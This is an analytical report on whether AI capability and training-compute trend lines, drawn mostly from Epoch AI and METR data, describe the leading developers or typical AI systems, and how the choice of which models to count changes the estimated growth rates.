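# Do AI capability and compute trends describe leading developers or the typical system?

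## What do headline AI trends measure, and what is a typical system?

Public discussion of how fast AI is advancing relies on a small number of graphs. Each plots a measurement of AI models, usually the computation used to train them or their test scores, against their release dates and draws a line through the points. Forecasters extend the line to guess when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, and some regulators set thresholds in the same units. A model here means one trained system, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, and developers are the companies and laboratories that train models.

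Almost all of these graphs show only the largest or best-scoring models, which come mostly from a few rich companies. A trend line through those models may describe the top of the field very well but be a poor guide to the systems a county hospital uses, or to what the fortieth-largest developer will release next year. How poor a guide it is depends on the measure and on which system counts as typical.

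### The measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). When developers do not publish the figure, analysts estimate it. They can multiply the operations the model performs per training example by the number of examples processed, or they can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and a guess at how busy the chips were. In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), both methods give about 5 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that trained on two graphics cards for less than a week. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, or about forty million times as much.

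A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score, often the percentage right. It can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get very high scores on WinoGrande, an easy test. Models reach near-top scores on most benchmarks within months or years, so no single benchmark can track a long trend.

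The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. It rests on a formula from educational testing, where students sit different exams:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the full set of results, so it can compare models that never took the same test. On two benchmarks of difficulty 145.4, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% if *α* is 0.08 and 72% if it is 0.21. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, at 166. Epoch tests models near the top first, and its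 launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes coverage of smaller models as "spottier".

A time horizon expresses test results as a length of time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for o3. This figure describes task difficulty. It does not mean that o3 works unattended for 110 minutes, or that it succeeds half the time on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon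 of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A record series includes only models that beat every earlier release, and the trend line is fitted to those models. It can be built from any of these measures. Ho and colleagues do this with their capability scores, and METR comes close. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR re-measured only 14 of 33 models, 11 of them record-setters. It left others out partly because they had been too far from the top at release to change the estimated trend. A record series cannot fall, and releases that don't set a record have no effect on it.

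### How the largest runs became the headline

The habit of plotting the biggest training runs goes back to *AI and compute*, which OpenAI published in May 2018. It charted fifteen systems, from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two board-game programs from Google's DeepMind. Training compute across them doubled every 3.4 months, a 300,000-fold increase in a little more than five years.

OpenAI disclosed its selection criteria in the chart's label, which describes results that were fairly well known, "used a lot of compute for their time", and came with enough published detail for an estimate. An appendix discussed newer results that had needed only modest compute, which OpenAI left out of the fit. OpenAI looked at single training runs rather than chip speeds or data-centre size because it considered compute per model the number most likely to track how powerful the *best* models are.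 That seems a fair reason for that purpose, but it does not make the trend line a description of AI research in general.

Some early readers distinguished headline results from typical systems. The forecasting group AI Impacts filed the finding a day later under the accurate title *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, treated it as a trend in the largest experiment each year and asked who could pay for the next ones. If AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and costs kept rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, a single experiment would cost $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, in five or six years. Allowing for cheaper hardware, Carey estimated that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. This limit applies only to the most expensive experiments, because it depends on the richest actor's budget. A project at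 a hundredth of that cost could keep growing for years after the leaders had run out of money.

In a footnote to *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel noted that the data cover only "the most well-resourced research projects". He wrote that the trend is obviously relevant for anyone who thinks progress depends on what the least constrained team can do, but implies rather little for those who think it depends on the computing power that talented researchers typically have.

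Others soon lost the distinction. The abstract of *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) opens with the claim that the computations "required for deep learning research" have been doubling every few months, and cites the 300,000-fold figure. This is odd because the paper later complains that academics and students can't afford to keep up, which means their own research wasn't following that trend.

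By 2021 the largest runs had left the line too. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling at the top between 2018 and 2021, against about ten in the three years before. Staying on trend would have taken an experiment with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Even this verdict leaned on a few estimates: a commenter cited an earlier calculation for one system, the StarCraft-playing AlphaStar, that was about twelve times Lyzhov's and would have put the trend roughly back on course. (Lyzhov defended the lower figure.)

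### Two meanings of "frontier", and Epoch AI's lists

"Frontier model" can mean a model among the largest by training compute when it came out, or a model among the best by score. Epoch AI's database uses the compute meaning, while Ho and colleagues use the term for models that push the state of the art in score at release. The two groups overlap a lot, but a model can belong to only one. AlphaGo Zero was at the frontier of compute but could only play Go. In Ho and colleagues' capability table, o3-mini scores higher than GPT-4.5 (2.29 versus 2.09), although OpenAI sold o3-mini as a small, cheap model.

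Epoch AI has also narrowed its compute cut-off for frontier models. In June 2026, the documentation for its *Data on AI Models* (2025) counted a model as frontier if it was in the top 10 by training compute at release. The cut-off is now the top 5. This change may have little effect on estimated growth rates, since Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found similar slopes for every cut-off from 1 to 20, but it has more effect on which models count as frontier.

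A model counts as "large-scale" if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that stays fixed. GPT-3 was at the top of the field when it appeared in 2020, with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is now a two-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4, so the number of large-scale models becomes a less useful measure of the frontier each year.

The widest of the three selected lists is that of notable models. Epoch AI puts a model on it for any one of these:

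- the best performance to date on a recognised benchmark, or other good evidence of being the best at a task of real interest
- more than 5,000 citations (Epoch's shorter summary has 1,000)
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the dearest model so far if that is more
- more than a million monthly users
- comparable historical importance, or a judgement by Epoch's staff that the model is just as notable

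When a developer releases a family of models in several sizes, Epoch AI's database favours the one that used the most compute. Epoch's examples of work that doesn't meet its notability criteria include a paper on small models trained on board games to study how performance scales. The paper was not highly cited, and the models were not meant to set a record. A great deal of ordinary research is similar, so even a model in the middle of the notable list is far from typical of everything that people train. The word "notable" is also easily dropped. In September 2025, the page for Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had a heading about the compute of "notable AI models", but the sentence beneath it referred to "AI models".

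### Four meanings of "typical"

"Typical" has the same trouble as "frontier", with more candidates. At least four are in use:

- The median released model. Rank every model that came out in a period and take the middle one. Obscure models count as much as famous ones.
- The median developer. Give each developer one entry, its best model, and take the middle. This suits questions about competition, or about how many actors could build something dangerous.
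- The usage-weighted average. Count each model in proportion to its users, or to the text it processes. This is closest to what people actually deal with.
- The median organisation's installed system. Ask each firm, school or agency what it runs today, old versions included, and take the middle answer.

An invented example shows how far these can differ. Ten companies each sell one model, and over two years each company replaces its model with a better one. The models are scored on a made-up scale. Company A's first model is so new and expensive that nobody uses it yet.

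| Company | Score at start | Share of users at start | Score after two years | Share of users after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 0% | 160 | 30% |
| B | 125 | 10% | 155 | 20% |
| C | 120 | 10% | 150 | 15% |
| D | 115 | 20% | 140 | 10% |
| E | 110 | 20% | 130 | 5% |
| F | 110 | 10% | 130 | 5% |
| G | 105 | 10% | 120 | 5% |
| H | 100 | 10% | 120 | 5% |
| I | 95 | 5% | 110 | 5% |
| J | 85 | 5% | 100 | 0% |

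Over two years, the best score rises from 130 to 160, or 15 points a year. The median of the ten models, which is halfway between the fifth and sixth scores, rises from 110 to 130, or 10 points a year. The usage-weighted average, which is the sum of each model's score multiplied by its share of users, rises from 110 to 146, or 18 points a year.

So average use improved faster than the best model, even though no company beat A, because people switched towards A, B and C. This switching added 14 points to the average, which would have reached only 132 if everyone had stayed with their original company.

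In this table the median model and the median developer have the same score because each company has one model. If company A also releases four small, cheap models that score 125 at the end, the median of the fourteen models drops to 125, though nobody is worse off and the median developer stays at 130. The trend for installed systems can be shown with a separate example that ignores the user shares. If sixty out of a hundred firms built their software on company D's first model and never updated it, the median installed system scores 115 at both dates, so its trend is flat.

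### Level and rate

People tend to confuse the claim that typical systems are worse than the best ones with the claim that typical systems improve more slowly. In the example, the median and the usage-weighted average are both below the best model at both dates, but the median's gap grows from 20 points to 30, while the usage-weighted average's gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

Systems that trail the best model by a constant delay score lower but improve at the same rate. If the best model gains 15 points a year and another group reaches each level exactly twelve months later, that group stays 15 points behind and also gains 15 points a year. A forecaster who uses the headline growth rate for that group will be right, but one who uses the headline level will predict each score a year too early. Evidence that most systems are behind therefore does not by itself show that the headline growth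 rate is wrong for them.

Whether typical models improve as fast as the best ones can also depend on the units. Suppose the best model's time horizon goes from one hour to four, and a typical model's from 15 minutes to one hour. Both have quadrupled, so they run in parallel on the usual logarithmic graph, but the gap in minutes has widened from 45 to 180. ECI points behave more like the logarithmic graph. Epoch AI notes that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that modelling assumptions fix the size of an ECI point, much as they do for IQ, and that ten points low on the scale need not be the same amount of improvement as ten points near the top. A claim that typical systems improve "half as fast" in ECI points therefore depends on those assumptions.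 Training compute doesn't have this problem, since an operation is the same unit in a small model as in a large one.

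## How does growth in training compute depend on which models are counted?

Training compute is the best measure for comparing the growth of the largest models with that of the rest, and records of it go back decades. The most detailed comparison appears to be Epoch AI's from May 2024. Its data stop before the largest training runs of 2025, but it splits the models into more groups than Epoch AI's later updates do.

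For each group, Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of training compute against release date and fitted a straight line. The slope gives the factor by which compute grew each year.

| Models in the fit | Period (to May 2024) | Growth per year | Uncertainty interval (mostly 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Top ten by compute at release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
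| Top ten by compute, recent years only | from 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| Top ten language models, recent years only | from mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

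Epoch AI advised summarising all this as growth of 4x to 5x a year for both notable and frontier models. That is a reasonable description of the years just before 2024. Over the whole period, though, training compute grew 4.1x a year for notable models and 5.3x for the top ten. Compounded from 2010 to May 2024, that difference means the top ten gained about 40-fold on the notable models as a whole.

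The line for all notable models comes closest to describing a typical model because it runs through the middle of the data, but individual models are scattered very widely around it. When Epoch AI repeated the regression in September 2025 with 428 models, it found growth of 4.7x a year (4.3x to 5.2x), though the headline above the regression gives 4.4x. Release date accounted for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. In 2023 alone, the listed models ranged from about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, for a small biology model and a drone-racing system, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a factor of a billion.

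Training compute grew much faster for language models than for anything else in the table. Epoch AI attributes this to language models starting small and catching up with the largest models of other kinds around 2020, when GPT-3 appeared. After that, the top ten language models grew at about 5x a year, like the rest of the frontier. Someone who extended the 9.5x trend for four more years would have expected about 8,000-fold growth, compared with 625-fold at 5x a year. A group of models that is catching up can outpace the frontier for several years, but its growth has to slow once it catches up.

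The three companies' intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that their rates differ. Epoch AI left out Anthropic because it was newer and had released few models. The choice of models also affects the estimated rate within a company. A fit to OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone gives growth of 10.9x a year, about double the rate for its top models in general. The interval for that estimate is wide, from 4.0x to 62.6x, and Epoch AI rightly put little weight on it.

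### Two Go programs and the choice of cut-off

The figure of 4.2x for the top ten after 2018 leaves out two of DeepMind's Go programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. An earlier Epoch AI survey of large models listed them as using more than ten times the compute of any earlier model, and found no other model that used that much compute until Meena, a Google chatbot from 2020. Epoch AI excluded the two programs because most of their compute went to simulating games to produce training data, which is an unusual way to use compute.

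Including the two programs lowers estimated growth after 2018 from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. Both figures come from fits in which the trend line can bend but must stay connected, so two very high points just before the bend make the line steeper before it and flatter after it. Epoch AI also tried fits in which the trend can jump, and these gave 4.4x with the two programs and 4.8x without them. Estimates of recent frontier growth from the same dataset therefore range from 3.3x to 4.8x a year, depending on whether the two programs are included and which type of curve is used. For the whole period from 2010, the estimate is 5.3x a year with or without them.

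The size of these two runs is now in doubt. The earlier survey put both above 10^23 FLOP. In its September 2025 table, Epoch AI lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 and AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20, at least 150 times lower, without an explanation. If the new values are right, both programs used less training compute than the translation system Google published in 2016, and neither was an outlier.

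Epoch AI found that training compute grew at similar rates (5.15x to 5.44x a year) whether it counted the top 5 models, the top 20, or any number in between. All sixteen groups consist of very large models, so the similarity is not evidence about growth among smaller models.

Changing the *kind* of rule had a much bigger effect. Epoch AI's 2022 paper counted a model as frontier if the logarithm of its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, that selects a bit more than a fifth of the models. Applied to the 2024 data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7x a year, slower than the 5.3x for the top ten and even the 4.1x for all notable models.

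A likely reason is that the number of models grew. Epoch AI's table has ten notable models from 2010 and 2011 together and 64 from 2023, so a fairly ordinary model could make the top ten in 2011, but only a very large one could in 2023. A top-ten rule therefore becomes stricter as the number of models grows, and the gap between the top ten and the middle of the field widens even if the relative spread of sizes stays the same. The older rule takes a roughly constant share of models, so it doesn't have this problem. Epoch AI prefers the top-ten rule because it is simpler and less sensitive to outliers, which are good reasons for other purposes. It is hard to say how much of the 40-fold gain comes from this effect, but the 3.7x result suggests that it could be most of it.

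### A forecast from June 2020

The choice of models mattered most for someone making a forecast in mid-2020, just after GPT-3. Using data up to that June, Epoch AI found that training compute had grown by 3.2x a year for notable models (2.7x to 3.8x) and 6.9x a year for frontier models (5.9x to 8.0x). Over five years, these rates compound to about 340-fold and 15,600-fold, so the second forecast is about 47 times the first.

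Both can be checked against later record-setting runs. The table below starts from GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020, and uses Epoch AI's estimates for the later models.

| Record run | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Forecast at 3.2x a year | Forecast at 6.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.0 × 10^24 | 6.9 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^26 |
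| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6.1 × 10^27 |

The largest run grew by 4.2x to 4.5x a year, depending on which of the three is used as the endpoint. The slower forecast was too low by a factor of about 4 by July 2025, and the faster one was too high by a factor of about 12. Past growth at the frontier therefore predicted later frontier growth less accurately than past growth across all notable models did. In 2024, Epoch AI judged that projections from this range of rates would still have been reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Adding Grok 4 makes that judgment hard to maintain for the 6.9x end of the range.

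The compute estimates are uncertain enough to affect this comparison. Epoch AI's methods documentation, *Estimation*, gives GPT-4 as an example of a "speculative" entry, meaning the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower. An error of only a factor of 3 would change the growth rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4 from 4.5x to anything between 3.0x and 6.7x, which covers nearly the whole disagreement between the two forecasts. The longer series to Grok 4 is less sensitive to error, and the same factor of 3 there gives a range of 3.4x to 5.3x.

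The median training compute of the 32 models from 2020 in Epoch AI's September 2025 table is about 10^21 FLOP. For the 64 models from 2023, it is about 7 × 10^22. The median therefore grew roughly 4.2x a year, faster than the 3.2x that the broad trend had implied and much slower than 6.9x. So growth sped up in the middle of the list and slowed at the top, and by 2023 the two rates were similar. This is a direct comparison, but it covers only three years and a selected list of models.

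Epoch AI's current estimate, from a September 2026 summary, is that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020 (4x to 6x). The largest run it knows of is still Grok 4. If the 5x trend had continued from there, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the time of that summary. Either such a run exists and nobody outside the company has been able to estimate its compute, or the biggest developers stopped enlarging their largest runs at the usual pace.

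The second explanation has some support. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies that spend heavily on experiments to find efficient training methods before they start a long run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers want to be sure they have the algorithm right before they commit to a large run. The Transformer article also notes that Grok 4 didn't seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, even though it had the most pretraining data of any model at the time.

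Frontier developers may also soon lose one source of compute growth, which is longer training runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027 (2025 to 2029). If they then stopped lengthening and nothing replaced that source of growth, compute growth of 5x a year would fall to about 3.6x. Developers could compensate by using more chips. The limit affects only the longest runs, so a company that trains its models for three weeks could keep lengthening its runs for years.

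### How compute is spread over models

Growth rates for groups of models don't show how many models are near the top at any one time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts that number. It matters for regulation because the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The forecast has six inputs. Three determine the size of each year's largest training run: the money invested in its hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. In the middle scenario, the largest run's compute keeps growing 4.6x a year, with a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Two more inputs are the number of notable models released each year and the number that use more than 10% of the largest run's compute. The last is the historical distribution of models' compute, measured as a fraction of the largest run's. Epoch AI adjusts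 this distribution to fit the expected number of models near the top, draws each year's models from it at random, and counts how many exceed each compute threshold.

The historical spread of training compute has a heavy tail, with a few models near the largest run and many far smaller. Epoch AI found that the shape of this spread varies a lot between years (using 2010's shape instead of 2017's can change predicted model counts by up to a factor of two), but it saw no clear trend from 2010 to 2024. If the spread relative to the largest run keeps the same shape, the median notable model's training compute grows at the same rate as the largest model's and stays a constant factor below it.

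In the middle scenario, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP reaches about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. By then 10^26 FLOP, which only frontier models had reached in 2025, would be about average for a notable model. When Epoch AI tested the method on past data, forecasts two years ahead missed the yearly counts by about 5 models on average and forecasts five years ahead by about 8.5.

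Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, approach the same problem from the other end. They start with the world's total compute for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1x a year, a figure they get by giving one published estimate (3.4x) three times the weight of another (6.3x). They assign 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% in 2027, and then divide this amount among models of different sizes with a simple rule:

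$$F(m) = \left(\frac{m}{M}\right)^{k}$$

Here *M* is the compute of the year's largest model, and *F(m)* is the fraction of the year's training compute that goes to models of size *m* or smaller. Between 2017 and 2023, *k* stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. When *k* is 1, models less than a tenth the size of the largest account for a tenth of the compute, so those within a factor of ten of it account for 90%. In 2023 this band did take about 90%, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP out of 1.35 × 10^26. The band below it, from a tenth to a hundredth of the largest, took 8.6%, and the next one took about 1%. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.010%, but its own FLOP numbers give 1%.)

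When *k* is 1, the rule implies that each band holds about the same number of models. The second band has a tenth of the compute of the first, but its models are also about a tenth of the size, so the compute is enough for about as many of them. The counts for 2023 fit this closely. Kumar and Manning found 5 models within a factor of about 3 of the largest run, 6 more down to a factor of 10, and 6 more down to a factor of about 30. In 2021 the same bands held 4, 15 and 8 models, so the close fit in 2023 may have been luck.

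Compute is therefore extremely concentrated, while the models are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the median notable model uses far less compute than the top models. By the medians above, it used about 1/300 as much as GPT-3 in 2020 and about 1/700 as much as Gemini Ultra in 2023. The median notable model of 2023 used about as much compute as OpenAI Five, a system for playing the video game Dota 2 that was near the top of the field at the end of 2019.

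Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP, close to the roughly 30 that Epoch AI expects at the start of 2027.

Model counts are much steadier when the threshold moves with the frontier. For each year from 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 14 to 16 new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. This stability results largely from their method, which takes a fixed rule for dividing compute and applies it to each year's largest run. The intervals are wide, from 6 models to 35, and the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

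Epoch AI gives lower figures for nearly the same quantity, with a historical median of 3 models a year above 10% of the largest run's compute and a middle scenario that reaches only 11 by 2030. The historical figures differ mainly because they cover different years. Epoch AI's median goes back to 2010, when far fewer notable models came out, while Kumar and Manning's counts come from years when many companies had begun to train large language models.

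The first part of 2025 looked more like the older pattern. In the Epoch AI table, which ends in early September 2025, 22 models from 2024 have at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run up to their release. Only four from 2025 do: Grok 3, GPT-4.5, the preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, and Grok 4. Grok 3 raised the record sevenfold, which left most of the other 2025 models below the one-tenth threshold, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just under it. Four is below Kumar and Manning's interval for 2025, which is 7 to 25. But the table doesn't cover the whole year, and tentative estimates in a separate Epoch AI list would add Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

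### Is compute becoming less concentrated?

According to Epoch AI, the number of models near the largest training run has grown by 11% a year since 2010, and the number of all notable models by 20%. These two growth rates don't establish Epoch AI's conclusion that, in relative terms, compute is "slightly less concentrated in the largest training runs over time". That conclusion would mean ordinary models were getting a growing share of the compute.

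A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a year has 40 models. Four are near the frontier and use, on average, 40% as much compute as the largest run, and the other 36 use 0.1% as much each. After ten years at Epoch AI's two growth rates, there are about 11 models near the frontier and 248 in all. If each group's average compute stays the same relative to the largest run, the largest run's share of all training compute falls from 61% to 21%, so compute becomes much less concentrated by this measure.

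But nearly all of the fall comes from the seven extra models near the frontier. If the total number of models had also grown by only 11% a year, the largest run's share would still have fallen to about 22%. The fast growth in small models contributes almost nothing because they use so little compute. The models near the frontier shrink from 10% of the list to less than 5%, but they still use 95% of the compute, compared with 98% at the start. Concentration therefore increases if it is measured by the share of models that account for nearly all the compute.

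The comparison also depends on which total Epoch AI uses. The 20% figure appears in its discussion of models near the frontier. Elsewhere in the same work, Epoch AI reports growth of 18% a year for notable models with a compute estimate and 12% for all notable base models, whether or not they have an estimate. The 11% growth near the frontier is only slightly slower than 12%. Epoch AI also calls the 11% trend weak, and its cautious scenario assumes a constant 3 models near the frontier each year.

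A better test is the share of each year's training compute that went into the largest run. Kumar and Manning give 78% for 2018, 46% for 2020 and 15% for 2022, and their totals imply 37% for 2023. The share was about 10% in 2024. Among 2025 models with estimates in the Epoch AI table, up to early September, Grok 4 accounts for 41% of the compute, and Grok 4, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 together account for 88%. These shares are too high because the table has no estimates for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others, but it would take a lot of missing compute to bring Grok 4's share down to 10%. The safest reading is that the share swings widely from year to year, depending on whether a developer has just done a much larger training run, with no dependable trend.

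### Which models are missing

All these figures come from models that Epoch AI knows about, considers notable and can estimate training compute for. Each condition excludes a different kind of model, and the exclusions don't all shift the measured trend in the same direction.

Epoch AI's notability criteria mainly exclude smaller models, so the median notable model is larger than the median of all trained models. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It counted 156 of them as notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The true number of models above that threshold could be four or more times the number projected from the notable list. Very close to the frontier, the criteria exclude almost no models, because a high training cost is enough to make a model notable.

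A constant bias would not change the measured growth rate, but this one is stronger for recent years. A small model usually becomes notable only after it gains citations or users, while a very large one qualifies on the day of release. The median notable model in the Epoch AI table rises from about 7 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023 to about 3 × 10^24 in 2024, a 44-fold increase in a year when no run beat the compute record. The number of models that used less than 10^22 FLOP falls from 24 of 64 in the 2023 list to 4 of 54 in the 2024 list. Many small models from 2024 had not yet qualified, since developers surely didn't stop making them in one year. Fitting a trend to the whole list up to the latest date therefore gives a growth rate that is too high. This may partly explain why the rate for notable models rose from 4.1x in the 2024 analysis to 4.7x in the 2025 one.

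The second problem is missing estimates. Of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, 44 had a compute estimate when Epoch AI made its projection in 2025. (The September 2025 table has more entries for 2023, probably because it also includes models built on other models and some later additions.) The direction of the bias depends on which models are missing. Academics forgetting to report the hardware for small models would make the recent average too high, while companies withholding details of very large models would make both that average and the growth rate at the frontier too low.

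Missing compute estimates are a serious problem because companies have become more secretive in recent years. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used more than 10^25 FLOP. Eight of them had no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out. When a large training run has no estimate, a smaller one takes its place in the top ten, which lowers the recent end of the frontier trend.

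Epoch AI estimates the missing training compute of some closed models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the closed model's score. The final estimate is the median across all the benchmarks. Epoch AI tested this method by hiding known compute figures and trying to recover them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high.

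This method tends to overestimate the compute used to train newer models. Developers learn to get the same score from less compute, so a new model with a good score can appear to have used more than it did. Epoch AI limits the problem by comparing closed models only with fairly efficient open ones, and it declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others. It also does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute when they answer. Where it does use the method, the error makes frontier growth look too fast, whereas a large training run missing from the data makes growth look too slow. Estimates can also change a lot when revised. GPT-4.5 appears with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the list of large models and with 2.1 × 10^26 in the Epoch AI table of September 2025, more than three times as much.

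People who reuse the database inherit these gaps and often exclude more models. Poleg's chart in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* assigns nearly all estimated compute to the United States and China after dropping every model that lacks a compute estimate or a country. None of these counts include models that a company never announces, including those it trains only for internal use. Estimates of the chips available to each company avoid this gap because they don't depend on a model being announced.

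## How much of the world's AI computing power do the leading developers use?

Chips are easier to track than training runs, because chipmakers report revenue and data centres need large amounts of electricity. Analysts can use this evidence to estimate how much computing power exists and roughly who has it.

The usual unit of AI computing power is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to this unit by their rated peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the speed of an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

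### Owners and users

Five American technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, and that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

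These figures are a poor guide to who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind's parent company owns many chips, but it rents out much of that capacity and uses more for advertising and search. Ranking developers by ownership would therefore put OpenAI near the bottom and greatly exaggerate DeepMind's resources. The rise from 63% to 71% also doesn't show that the leading developers' share of use grew, because all the big owners except Meta run large cloud businesses with many kinds of customer.

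Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) directly estimates how much AI computing power five developers use. The 2024 figures below come mostly from the accompanying methodology, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
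| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |
| Total | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | |

Here, a developer "uses" all the chips that are installed and available to it, whether or not they are busy. This includes chips for research, training and serving users.

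The evidence behind the five rows varies a lot in quality. OpenAI has published its total power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate computing power from these figures, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. The mix matters because newer chips provide more computing per watt. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, while the newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s for the end of 2025, very close to the main estimate. But the same calculation gives 506,000 for the end of 2024, about 30% above the figure in the table.

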